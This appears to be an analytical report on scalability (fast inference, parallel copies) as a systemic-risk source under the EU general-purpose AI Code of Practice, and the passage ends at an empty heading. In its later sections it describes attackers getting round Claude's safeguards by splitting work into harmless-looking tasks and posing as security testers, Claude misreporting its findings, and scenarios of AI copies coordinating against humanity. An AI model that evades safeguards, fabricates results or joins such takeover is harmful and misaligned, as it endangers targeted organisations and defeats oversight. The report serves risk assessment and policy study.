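# Scalability of inference as a source of systemic risk in the EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI

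## What does the Code say about scalability, and what must a provider do about it?

The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary rulebook of the European Union. Companies that develop AI models can sign and follow it to show that they comply with the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. The Code's chapter on safety and security applies only to the most advanced models, and an appendix to the chapter lists scalability among the factors that might give rise to large-scale harm. In the Code, scalability is a property of a model that makes it possible, for example, to process large volumes of data, get outputs quickly, or run many copies at once.

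Inference means running a trained model to produce outputs. It happens each time someone sends the model a request, and the computation it uses is called inference compute. Training produces the model's weights, which are a file of numbers, so an operator with enough chips can load them many times and run many instances (or copies) of the model at once, each on its own task.

### The law behind the entry

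The AI Act has rules for general-purpose AI models, which can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and which other companies can build into their own products. Providers have extra duties for models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk. Under Article 3(65), a systemic risk must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", which Article 3(64) defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either through the models' reach or through actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Finally, it must be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", from the model to the products and firms that depend on it.

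Under Article 51, a model can enter this group in two ways. The first is by having high-impact capabilities, which the law presumes once the model's training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). Otherwise, the European Commission can designate a model by decision if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, taking into account criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. The Commission's *Article 51* page, which reproduces the law as of 27 July 2026, after a package of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus, shows no change to either route. The threshold counts only the computation used in training, not the computation used to run the model for its users.

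Under Article 55, a provider of a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk must also evaluate the model, report serious incidents, keep the model secure, and assess and mitigate systemic risks "including their sources". That phrase is the legal basis for the Code's list of sources, which includes scalability.

The Commission published the Code on 10 July 2025. Independent experts drafted it in a process with many stakeholders, and the Commission and the AI Board have since confirmed that it is an adequate tool for showing compliance, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). The signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, while xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Signing is voluntary, and a provider may prove compliance by other means. The European Commission's Q&A page, *General-Purpose AI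 Models in the AI Act*, adds that the AI Office, which supervises these models for the Commission, may count commitments under the Code in the provider's favour when setting a fine. However, adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance, according to the Code's own statement of objectives.

The duties began to apply in August 2025, but the AI Office had no power to enforce them until 2 August 2026 (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). Models already on the market when the duties began have one more year (European Commission, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*). The Office can now demand information, obtain access to a model to test it, require a provider to reduce a risk, and restrict or recall a model. It can also fine providers up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever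 is higher (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes technical talks with providers as the "first tool of choice", but the Office sent its first formal requests for information within weeks, on 24 August 2026. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55, as Mätzler reported in December in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

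### The entry and its neighbours

Appendix 1.3 of *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, sorts the possible sources of systemic risk into three groups. Capabilities are what a model can do, such as finding flaws in software. Propensities are what it tends to do, such as producing false statements. The third group, in Appendix 1.3.3, is "model affordances and other systemic risk sources", which covers how a model is configured, what properties it has, and the setting in which it reaches the market. Point (2) of that group reads in full: "scalability (e.g. enabling high-volume data processing, rapid inference, or parallelisation)".

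The chapter does not define scalability in its glossary or explain its three examples, but their ordinary technical meanings are clear enough. High-volume data processing refers to how much material a model can process, such as a million emails where a human reader would manage a few hundred. Rapid inference refers to how quickly the model produces an output, and parallelisation to how many tasks run at once. If one instance needs ten minutes for a task, it completes 144 a day. If it ran ten times as fast, it would complete 1,440. A hundred instances at the original speed would complete 14,400, though each task would still take ten minutes. An operator can therefore increase volume with faster inference, more instances or both, but only faster inference shortens the wait for one result.

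The three examples are illustrations, and a provider could find that its model is scalable in some other way. A signatory has to consider scalability itself, because "include" introduces the list in Appendix 1.3.3, and under the glossary "including" and its grammatical variants introduce a minimum set. But the appendix treats everything on its lists as only a *potential* source of systemic risk, so a signatory may conclude that scalability is not a source of such risk in its case.

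Point (1) of the same appendix is one of several passages easily confused with this one. It covers access to tools, physical systems and computational power, with the example of a model that can thereby increase its speed of operations. This overlaps with rapid inference, and the Code does not define the boundary between the two. A workable distinction is that point (1) concerns the resources a model gets, while point (2) concerns how readily the model turns resources into work. Speeding up a model by giving it more chips would then fit point (1) better, while redesigning it to run faster on the same chips would fit point (2) better.

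Point (8) concerns the number of business users and end-users, which the AI Act calls reach. Reach and scalability often grow together, but not always. A single customer may run a thousand instances overnight, while a chatbot with a hundred million users may answer each of them once a week. Point (12) concerns interactions with other AI models and systems. A thousand instances that sort separate piles of documents run in parallel without interacting. If they exchange messages, point (12) applies as well as the point on scalability.

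In Appendix 1.2.2, "high velocity" is a characteristic of a risk, which "can materialise rapidly, potentially outpacing mitigations", whereas scalability is a property of a model. A slow model could still contribute to a fast harm. For example, one convincing false report about a bank might start a run on it within hours, even if the model took a long time to write it. Some harms might also take years to build up even when a very fast model contributes to them.

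The entry does not mention price, and it uses neither the word "cheap" nor the word "amplifier". The chapter comes closest to cost in Measure 7.5, where one example of information for the AI Office is a new architecture that materially improves computational efficiency. It is therefore an interpretation, though a reasonable one, to say that low cost is part of the danger or that scalability multiplies other risks. Fast and parallel use on a large scale is hard to pay for unless each output costs little, and the glossary defines a systemic risk source as a factor that "alone or in combination with other factors" might give rise to systemic risk. However, that definition fits a factor that creates a risk by itself as well as it fits one that increases an existing risk.

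### From the list to the Model Report

To see what a signatory must do with the entry, suppose a provider is about to release a model that works ten times as fast as its predecessor and scores the same on every benchmark.

The provider begins by identifying risks under Measure 2.1. It lists risks that could stem from the model, drawing on five broad types (public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights, and society as a whole). It then analyses the characteristics of each risk, including its sources, and decides on that basis which risks are systemic. This analysis has to cover the effect of the tenfold speed. For privacy, for instance, the provider might consider whether the new model makes it practical to search far more personal data than before. Every signatory must treat four risks as identified, whatever this analysis shows: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear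 attacks or accidents; loss of control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Speed can therefore matter for these four only in the later steps.

Under Measure 2.2, the provider then writes scenarios describing how each identified risk might come about. The Code requires only that their number and level of detail be "appropriate", and it gives no example scenario about speed. Its description of the cyber risk does include "attack scaling" as an example, so a provider might describe an attacker who uses the faster model to probe many companies for the same flaw before any of them has fixed it.

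Measure 3.3 then requires the provider to model each risk by specifying the pathways through which it might materialise. The model must build on the scenarios and on the information from Measure 2.1, including what the provider learned about sources. Under Measure 3.4, the provider estimates the probability and severity of the harm. It may express the estimate as a verbal score such as "moderate", a matrix, or a range of percentages set against a range of damage in euros. Tenfold speed might raise the probability, the severity, both or neither. The Code has no formula linking speed to either, and a provider with good grounds could record the same estimate as for the old model.

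The provider may also have little direct evidence. Measure 3.2 requires tests of a model's "capabilities, propensities, affordances, and/or effects", and the "and/or" allows the provider to test what one instance can do without ever running a hundred together.

Under Measure 4.1, the provider decides whether the risks are acceptable. For each of the four specified risks, it must define measurable risk tiers in terms of capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. It *may* add propensities, risk estimates or "other suitable metrics", which could include a measure of speed or parallel use, but the provider does not have to include one. Some critics object to capability-based tiers for this reason. The Code gives a stronger basis for considering scalability in the safety margin that the provider must add to its criteria. The margin has to allow for limitations, changes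 and uncertainties in the sources of systemic risk, and the Code lists scalability as a potential source. A provider that expects to make its model faster after release would therefore have reason to leave a larger margin. The final determination must also take into account all the findings of the risk identification and analysis.

If the provider finds the risks unacceptable, it may not proceed until it has made them acceptable, for example by restricting the release or adding safeguards. The Code gives eight examples of safety mitigations. They include monitoring inputs and outputs and limiting access to vetted users, but not capping speed or the number of simultaneous instances. A provider could still adopt such a cap, since these are only examples.

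All this goes into the Model Report, in which a signatory describes a model's risks and safeguards to the AI Office, normally by the time it places the model on the market. Measure 7.1 calls for a high-level description of the model's architecture, capabilities, propensities and affordances, and how they differ from those of the provider's other models. If the provider treats speed as an affordance, as the Code's list suggests, a tenfold difference in speed belongs in that description even if the benchmark scores are identical. The report must also include the results of the risk modelling and a detailed justification for why the risks are acceptable.

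The provider must also keep its report up to date after release. Suppose it had launched the model at the old speed and made it ten times faster six months later. Measure 7.6 requires an update when the provider has reasonable grounds to believe that its justification no longer holds. Such grounds include a material change in affordances, for example through more inference compute. If the provider makes the change deliberately and offers it on the market, it must complete a full new assessment and update the report before customers get the faster version.

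### Three further places

The chapter also covers the same subject at three points outside this sequence. In recital (b), the signatories recognise that their assessments should include, so far as they can reasonably foresee them, "the computing resources available at inference time", because these matter to a model's effects and may, for example, alter how well safeguards work. Recitals guide the reading of the commitments but add none of their own, so a provider could not satisfy or breach this one in isolation. The recital does make it harder to argue that a test with a small computing budget is enough to assess a model that customers will run with a large one.

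Measure 1.2 is more concrete. Under it, signatories run lighter evaluations, such as automated ones, between full assessments, at trigger points they define themselves. The examples of what a trigger may be based on include inference compute and affordances, as well as time, training compute and user access. A provider could therefore commit to re-testing whenever the number of instances one customer may run doubles, but it could also re-test every few months without using any trigger tied to inference.

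Appendix 2.2 may matter most for the fast model in the example. A provider can treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than an older one that has already passed assessment, which exempts it from several duties, including giving independent evaluators free access to the model and publishing a summary of the Model Report. The new model must meet three conditions. First, the provider must foresee no materially different way in which the risk could arise. Second, the new model's scores on relevant light benchmarks must be no higher than the old one's, apart from negligible or harmless gains. Third, there must be no known difference in characteristics, including affordances, that could reasonably be expected to materially increase the risk. The fast model easily meets the benchmark condition. Whether it meets the other two depends on what its speed makes possible, so a provider could lose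 its exemption because of a change in scalability alone. The provider initially makes that judgement itself and must explain it in the Model Report.

### How scalability became an affordance

The word "scalability" came into the Code from the AI Act. Annex XIII, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces on its website, lists the criteria by which the Commission may designate a model as posing systemic risk. Point (e) covers "benchmarks and evaluations of capabilities of the model", including its adaptability to learn new tasks, "its level of autonomy and scalability", and the tools it can access. The European Commission's *Recital 111* page shows the same phrase about autonomy and scalability in the Act's preamble. The Act thus treats scalability as one of the things to consider when evaluating a model's capabilities, which helps to decide whether the strict rules apply to it. Under the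 Code, scalability helps providers whose models are already subject to those rules to analyse the risks.

In its questions and answers on general-purpose models, the European Commission wrote that even a model less advanced than the leading ones can carry systemic risk, and it named "reach, scalability, or scaffolding" as ways this might happen. Scaffolding is the software around a model that lets it use tools and work through a task in steps. The Commission's statement was already in the December 2024 copy of the page, *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), and was still there in March 2025. It is in slight tension with Article 3(65), which ties systemic risk to the capabilities of the most advanced models. The Commission resolves this by relying on Article 51(1)(b), under which an equivalent *impact* is enough for designation, and its page names scalability among the criteria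 for such a decision.

The Code's drafters at first followed the Act closely. The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (December 2024) lists "Autonomy, scalability, adaptability to learn new tasks" as a single item among the capabilities in section 3.4.1, and all three terms come from point (e) of Annex XIII. Its separate list of affordances, in section 3.4.3, includes computational power, the number of users and interactions with other AI, but not scalability. By July 2025 the drafters had split this item. Autonomy and the learning of new tasks became two separate capabilities, while scalability moved to the affordances and gained its three examples. The move happened either in the third draft, of March 2025, or in the last revision after it, and the final chapter doesn't explain why.

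The drafters may have moved scalability from capabilities to affordances because running a thousand copies of a model does not make it more skilled. The final text's phrase "model properties" also suits scalability better than "capabilities" does. But because the drafters also rewrote the rule on risk tiers, the move had the side effect of limiting how providers can use scalability to define them. In the second draft, a provider could define its tiers by capabilities, harmful scenarios, expected harm or the "expected scale and type of use of the model". The final text requires providers to base tiers on capabilities and no longer mentions scale of use. A provider could have built a tier directly on scalability if it had stayed on the list of capabilities, but as an affordance it can only be an optional addition.

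## Why would fast, cheap and parallel copies make a risk larger?

The Code doesn't explain how speed or copying would lead to harm. Writers on artificial intelligence have discussed that question since the 1990s, mostly by imagining machines with human-level skill. They start from the fact that a skilled worker takes about two decades to raise and educate, whereas anyone with the right hardware can copy a program in the time it takes to load a file.

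### The argument before the Code

In *If Uploads Come First*, the economist Robin Hanson (1994) expected "fast and cheap replication" to let "uploads", human minds copied into computers, multiply quickly and drive wages down. Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, extended the point to any mind that runs on a computer, and treated speed and copying as separate advantages. A mind that thinks 10 percent faster than an equally skilled rival gains more than a month of thinking time each year. Copying requires only access to hardware, so hardware limits the number of digital minds much as food and medicine limit a human population. Sotala added that copies with identical goals could work together without the free riding that weakens large human groups, though copied humans might co-operate no better than people do now.

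The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a similar distinction in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). According to *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group post on the chapter from the same year, a speed superintelligence does what a human does but faster, while a collective superintelligence combines many smaller intellects and is best at tasks that divide into parts. These roughly match the Code's "rapid inference" and "parallelisation", although Bostrom meant systems that far outperform people. In the post's example, a person working at ten times normal speed would find a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, but ten people searching in parallel would find it only a little sooner than one.

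Holden Karnofsky argued on the blog Cold Takes, in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), that machines could be dangerous without being smarter than people, because they could outnumber them. Karnofsky supposed that a developer trains the first human-level AI in about 2036 with 10^30 operations, and that each copy needs 10^14 operations per second to run. The computation used for training would then be enough to run one copy for 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years. The developer could therefore use its training hardware to run several hundred million copies for a year, equal to 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population.

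Karnofsky took the assumptions from Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, but set the computation needed to run a copy at a tenth of the report's central estimate. If a copy needed ten times as much computation, there would be about 30 million copies. Karnofsky notes that the report's central assumptions, taken together, would give even more than several hundred million. The post also assumes that the copies co-ordinate against humanity, so it addresses how bad such an event could be and gives no reason to think it likely.

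Dario Amodei heads Anthropic, one of the Code's signatories. His essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) describes a future model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields. Its developer could use the training hardware to run millions of instances, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed. Amodei called this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and wrote mainly about its benefits. In January 2026, he used the same picture in *The Adolescence of Technology* to describe risks, asking readers to imagine 50 million such geniuses who take ten mental actions for every one a human takes.

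Two catalogues of AI risk sources are closer to the Code in form. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2024) draws on 86 documents and lists 50 sources. One is "High-speed AI operations", which can lead to errors that people cannot detect and correct in time. Others cover the dominance of a few models and the wide use of common platforms, but none covers copying. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) mentions scale repeatedly, for example in entries on disinformation and on cyberattacks that expand at low cost. It also lists "self-proliferation", in which a system copies itself to other computers. Both teams hoped to inform the EU's guidance, and the second put its catalogue in the public domain so that drafters could paste from it, but that doesn't show that the Code's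 drafters used either list.

### How many copies could a training budget run?

Karnofsky's calculation can be repeated for a current model. Let N be the number of parameters (the numbers that make up the weights) and D the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training data. Training takes about 6ND operations, and generating text takes about 2N per token. According to *The Robot Data Factory* (2026), training uses six operations per parameter for each token because the forward pass, which runs the model, takes two and the backward pass, which calculates how to adjust the weights, takes four. Generation needs only the forward pass. *Online Speculative Decoding* (2023) credits the three-to-one ratio of training to generation operations per token to work by Kaplan and colleagues in 2020, and *Closing the Loop* (2026) still describes 2N and 6N per token as the usual approximation.

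Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6ND operations, and generating one token takes about 2N, so the computation used for training could generate about three times as many tokens as the model was trained on. For a model with 100 billion parameters trained with 10^25 operations, the threshold in the AI Act, the same computation could generate 5×10^13 tokens. One instance writing 50 tokens a second continuously produces about 1.6 billion tokens a year, so that computation could keep about 32,000 instances running for a year. If training took three months, the same hardware could run about 127,000 instances at once for the next three months.

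This is far below Karnofsky's number, mainly because the training budget is 100,000 times smaller. Each instance also takes a tenth as much compute to run, at 10^13 operations per second. A million instances of the same model, which is closer to Amodei's picture, would take a budget of about 3×10^26 operations.

The figure of 32,000 instances is closer to an upper limit than a forecast for that hardware, because the estimate leaves out several demands on computation and memory. A model relates each new token to the text before it through a mechanism called attention, and the fuller formula in *Scale or Reason?* (2025) has terms that grow with the square of the text's length. The model must also process its instructions and any documents it receives, which *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) counts separately. If an instance processes nine tokens for each one it generates, with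 the same computation per token, the 32,000 instances become 3,200. At two bytes per parameter, the weights alone take up 200 gigabytes of memory, and each instance needs more as its text grows. In practice, according to *Online Speculative Decoding*, inference uses far less arithmetic than the machines could perform.

For models that use only part of their weights for each token, N should include only the active parameters, as in *Hugging Carbon* (2026). A model with a trillion parameters, of which 100 billion are active, would give the same result here but need ten times the memory for its weights. A provider can also buy more hardware than it used for training. The developer pays for training only once, so in that sense each further copy is cheap.

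### More events at the same rate

The simplest way scale increases harm is by multiplying it. If one output in 10,000 causes some harm, a million outputs cause about 100 harms and a hundred million cause about 10,000. The model is no more dangerous per use, and its benefits may grow in the same proportion. Deliberate misuse has no such benefits to offset the harm. A fraudster who once had to pay people to write personal messages can have a model write a million of them. Gipiškis and colleagues make a similar point about attackers who automate the search for software flaws.

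However, more output does not always have more effect. Simon, Altay and Mercier argued in 2023 that human attention limits what mass-produced content can achieve. If the number of false articles grew a thousandfold, most would go unread because readers would have no more time to read them. A commenter under *Superintelligence 5* described a similar limit in science, where researchers in each field can read only so many papers, and estimated that significant advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000. Others replied that earlier scientists had made the easier discoveries. Neither side in this informal exchange had data that could settle the question.

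The argument that people's limited attention caps the harm is convincing for propaganda aimed at a general audience. It is weaker for fraud, because each message goes to a different person and competes only with the rest of that person's inbox. It hardly applies to a program that scans computers for flaws, since nobody has to read anything for the scan to succeed. Limited attention can also make an attack possible. A public office that must read every submission could come to a halt if someone sent it 100,000 plausible ones.

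### A rare event becomes likely

Some harms need to happen only once to be serious. If an event has probability p in each of n independent attempts, the chance that it happens at least once is 1−(1−p)^n. If p is one in a million, that chance is about 10 percent after 100,000 attempts, 63 percent after a million, and 95 percent after three million.

At 10,000 tokens per attempt, a million attempts take 10^10 tokens, which the 32,000 instances in the example above would generate in under two hours. Tests before release usually involve far fewer attempts. A provider that makes 10,000 attempts has only about a 1 percent chance of seeing the event even once, so a model can pass its tests and still be almost certain to produce the event in wide use.

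The formula depends on conditions that often don't hold. Repetition doesn't help if the task is beyond the model, because p is then zero. Attempts that repeat the same mistake aren't independent, so a million of them may help no more than a few hundred independent ones. An attacker also has to recognise the one success among the failures, which is easy when the goal is to open a locked account but much harder when it is a new chemical process that only a laboratory can check. The mechanism is therefore strongest for digital tasks with quick and clear feedback. It also applies to accidents, such as one agent in a million deleting a critical database, because the harm occurs whether or not anyone recognises it.

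### Action faster than people can respond

Suppose a company's AI agent starts sending wrong payments, and staff need 30 minutes to notice and stop it. An agent that sends one payment a minute would send 30 in that time. An agent ten times as fast would send 300, and a hundred of these faster agents would send 30,000. The damage before anyone steps in is the number of agents, times the speed of each, times the response time.

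When each step of a task depends on the one before, extra copies help much less than extra speed. An intruder who needs ten hours to work through a network step by step would gain little from a hundred copies, but at ten times the speed would finish in one hour, perhaps before anyone has read the first alert. Sotala uses Amdahl's law to describe the limits of parallel work. If a fraction f of a task can run in parallel, n processors speed it up by a factor of 1/((1−f)+f/n). When 90 percent of a task can run in parallel, a thousand processors make it only 9.9 times faster, and no number could make it more than ten times faster.

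The same reasoning shows that physical steps limit the gain from faster thinking. A project that needs 60 days of thinking and 40 days of waiting for deliveries and experiments would still take more than 40 days if the thinking became a hundred times faster. Amodei accepts this limit, noting that cells and animals "run at a fixed speed" and that many experiments must be done in sequence, but he expects AI to find ways around some of the delays over time. Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024) replied that human failings, institutions and laws would slow progress more than Amodei allows.

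These obstacles restrain harmful projects less than useful ones. A company with a new drug must wait for clinical trials, while a criminal group ignores such rules. Amodei writes that an AI with good values would respect legal limits, but that an AI without good values would raise the question of risk again. Physical delays still slow harmful projects, so speed should be a greater concern in cyberattacks and financial trading than in making weapons. Even in fast digital systems, people can prepare for faults. For example, a payment system can stop automatically after 50 unusual transfers, without waiting for staff to read their messages.

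### Shared flaws

Suppose 10,000 copies of a model are running, and each has a 0.1 percent chance of failing on a given day. If the failures are independent, about 10 copies will fail that day, and the number will almost certainly be between 1 and 25. If the failures are fully correlated, there is a 99.9 percent chance that no copy fails and a 0.1 percent chance that all 10,000 do. The average is 10 in both cases. A hospital group or a bank could keep staff ready to handle ten failures a day, but those staff could do little on a day when every copy failed.

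Real copies fall somewhere in between. They have the same weights but receive different inputs, and most systems choose words with some randomness. Failures are likely to coincide when something reaches all the copies at once, such as a faulty update or malicious text on a website they all consult. The problem can also extend beyond a single model. Gipiškis and colleagues warn of correlated failures when many products depend on a few large models, and of sudden market falls when many financial firms use similar ones. According to Amodei, training methods common across the industry could also fail "in a correlated way".

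Correlation also changes the calculation for rare events. If each of a million copies has a one-in-a-million chance of failing in a given situation, the chance of at least one failure is 63 percent when the copies fail independently, but only one in a million when they all fail together. Fully correlated failures are therefore less frequent but much worse, because every copy fails at once. An estimate that treats the same rare failure as both nearly certain and fully correlated contradicts itself.

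Identical copies also have a safety advantage, since a provider that finds a flaw in the weights can correct it for every customer it serves with one update, whereas a company cannot retrain 10,000 employees overnight. But the provider has to find the flaw first, and it cannot update copies that others have downloaded and run themselves.

### Defenders can run copies too

Anyone who can afford many instances can use them to look for flaws in software, watch for fraud or check the work of other instances. In the example of the one-in-a-million event, if defenders used their own copies to find and fix weaknesses until an attacker's chance per attempt fell to one in ten million, the probability of at least one success in a million attempts would fall from 63 percent to about 10 percent. Defenders may also have far more hardware than attackers. Sotala estimated that a digital mind could spread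 about 12,000 copies over hijacked personal computers, assuming each copy needs 10^13 operations per second and the computers are a hundred times as powerful as those of 2012. The 100-billion-parameter model above needs the same amount of arithmetic, but its 200 gigabytes of weights would not fit in an ordinary home computer's memory.

Karnofsky argues that a balance of power among many companies and governments with their own AI would not help if AI systems everywhere took the same side against people, because the systems' total number and resources would then matter most. This argument applies only to a broad loss of control. If a criminal misuses one company's model, there is no reason to expect the models that protect banks and hospitals to join in.

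Amodei's reply, which also covers such cases, is that some technologies favour the attacker, so even a large number of well-behaved systems may not stop a few harmful ones. That is plausible where the attacker needs only one success and the defender has to protect everything. It is less clear for software, because a single repair can protect every user, although people and organisations still have to install it. If a model finds a flaw in an hour and a hospital takes three weeks to approve the update, the attacker has three weeks to exploit the flaw, however many copies the defenders run.

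## What do experiments and incidents show about scale?

### What inference costs

Who can afford to run thousands of instances depends on the price of inference, which has fallen quickly. In 2025, the research group Epoch AI measured how fast the price of reaching a fixed score on six benchmarks had fallen over three years. The declines ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold a year, and the price of matching GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year. GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023. By December 2024, Phi 4 scored higher on the same questions at $0.12 per million tokens. A million attempts at a task, at 10,000 tokens each, would have cost $375,000 at the first price and $1,200 at the second. Epoch warned that the fastest declines were recent and might not last.

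Other estimates differ, partly because they hold different things constant. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) found that token prices fell about 600-fold between 2020 and 2026, or roughly threefold a year. Prices halved every 1.10 years for the cheapest class of models and every 1.55 years for the middle class. These declines are much slower than Epoch's, probably because the models in each class also improved, so buyers got more for each token. For coding, *Inference costs for hard coding tasks halve* estimates that the cost of a fixed score on one benchmark halved every one to two and a half months, depending on the statistical method. That is close to Epoch's range, which corresponds to halving every 1.2 to 3.8 months.

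*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) points out that much of the recent progress on benchmarks has required more expensive models, so cheaper tokens do not make the best models cheap. A fraudster who needs only the skill of a model from two years ago benefits fully from falling prices, while an attacker who needs the strongest model available may not. Epoch's figures separate price from capability because they hold performance fixed, but they measure only the cost of using a model at scale, not the resulting harm.

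METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated a break-in by OpenAI's agents. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that OpenAI let it run the model GPT-5.6 Sol at up to 400 million tokens a minute. That is enough for about 13,000 instances at once, if each writes 50 tokens a second and reads nine tokens for every one it writes. METR used the model to go through about 1,300 records of agents' work, many of them millions of tokens long, at an estimated cost of $400,000 over six days. METR judged that people could not have done the same investigation in the time available. The model also made mistakes, such as overlooking a large amount of data for one chart, and METR did not notice some of them for a while.

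### Predicting rare outputs from small tests

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to estimate from a small test what will happen when a model is widely used. The method is meant to catch rare behaviours that tests before release would miss.

A model's answers to the same query can vary. A query that gets a refusal 999 times out of 1,000 still has a 0.1 percent chance of getting a harmful answer, and the researchers call this chance its elicitation probability. They estimate it for every query in the test and keep the ten highest values. They assume that −ln Q(n) = C·n^(−k), where Q(n) is the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds. They then fit the constants C and k to those ten values and use the formula to estimate Q(n) for a larger n.

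For example, suppose the worst of 100 queries has a one-in-a-million chance (10^−6) of producing the behaviour, and the worst of 1,000 has a one-in-10,000 chance (10^−4). The exponent has shrunk by a third, from −6 to −4, and the method assumes it will shrink by another third with each further tenfold increase in queries. The worst of 10,000 queries would then have a chance of about 0.2 percent, and the worst of 100,000 about 1.7 percent.

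Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 queries for each. When they used 900 queries to predict the worst of 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 72 percent across all test sizes and models. The average error on a logarithmic scale was a factor of about 50, so the remaining forecasts were often far off. The method underestimated the risk 34 percent of the time, while a simpler statistical method did so 72 percent of the time. It also worked fairly well for multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown, where its forecasts of the highest probability were off by an average of 5 percentage points.

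This is the clearest evidence that use at scale raises a risk by itself, because only the number of queries changes, not the model or the type of query. It also shows a weakness in applying the formula for rare events. The formula needs the average probability over all queries, but a few unusual queries can account for most of that average, and a small test will usually miss them.

However, the experiments measured outputs, not harm. Most tracked the probability of one fixed sentence or keyword, which is easier to calculate than whether an answer would help someone. The forecasts also covered at most 1,000 times as many queries as the test, so a provider with 1,000 test queries would have evidence for the method only up to about a million queries. And the test queries and the later queries came from the same source, whereas a real attacker would change approach after each refusal.

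### More attempts and longer runs

Repetition can also make a model succeed at tasks that it usually fails. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, gave DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct up to 250 attempts at each problem in SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software faults. It solved 15.9 percent of the problems with one attempt and 56 percent with 250. Repetition alone let this weaker model overtake the best system at the time, which solved 43 percent with one attempt.

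Extra attempts helped greatly with some problems and hardly at all with others. If every problem had offered the same 15.9 percent chance of success on each attempt, 20 attempts would have solved about 97 percent of them, but the model still failed on 44 percent after 250. Brown and colleagues add that the gains from extra attempts improve performance where a computer can check the answers, as in coding and formal proofs.

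The UK government's AI Security Institute has studied how inference compute affects AI models' hacking performance. Its paper *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on two simulated networks. One requires a 32-step attack on a company, and the other a 7-step attack on an industrial control system. Each tenfold increase in inference compute added about the same amount of progress, and the gains showed no sign of levelling off.

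Each equal gain therefore costs ten times as much as the one before. But if the price of a given level of performance fell 40-fold a year, as Epoch found for the science questions, an attacker could buy ten times as much inference for the same money after seven or eight months.

AISI varied the budget for each model separately, so these results show an effect of compute separate from that of capability. They concern the length of a run, not the number of copies. They also show that capability and compute reinforce each other. In a related comparison conducted with the company Irregular, AISI found that larger budgets helped both older and newer models, but newer models could make good use of more tokens.

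In May 2026, AISI reported that a newer version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had completed the 32-step attack in 6 of 10 attempts and the industrial attack, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10. If the true success rate on the industrial attack is 30 percent and attempts are independent, an attacker who tries ten times has a 97 percent chance of at least one success. But ten runs are too few to estimate the rate precisely, and the defenders of a real network might notice the first failed attempt and block the rest.

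Success on these tests depends so much on the token budget that AISI caps it when estimating the length of hacking tasks a model can complete. AISI's researchers said that without the cap, success rates would be too high for a reliable estimate, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

### An espionage campaign against 30 targets

In September 2025, Anthropic discovered that a group was using its coding tool, Claude Code, to try to break into the networks of technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers chose roughly 30 targets, and instances of Claude worked on several at the same time. A few of the attempts succeeded.

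Claude carried out 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. In one example, it spent one to four hours finding a weakness and preparing to exploit it, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. If four hours of Claude's work needed ten minutes of review, one person could in principle supervise about 24 such intrusions at once. In its shorter account of the campaign, Anthropic estimates four to six critical human decisions per hacking campaign. It first gave the peak rate there as "thousands of requests per second" and a day later corrected this to "thousands of requests, often multiple per second", which lowered the claimed speed by a factor of several hundred or more.

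Errors limited what the attackers could gain from this speed. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up. For example, it reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as a secret discovery. The attackers had to check its results, so each additional instance gave them more to check. The sustained, high volume of activity also eventually led Anthropic to detect the attack.

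The campaign shows that attackers can use speed and parallel instances in practice, but not how much these added to the harm. Anthropic says the attack was possible because of the models' intelligence, their ability to act with little supervision, and their access to software tools. The attackers also got past Claude's safeguards by dividing the work into harmless-looking tasks and claiming to be testing a client's defences. Nobody knows how many of the 30 targets the same group would have broken into with a slower model or with human hackers alone. The evidence comes from one company, which could see only how the attackers used Claude.

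### The break-in at Hugging Face

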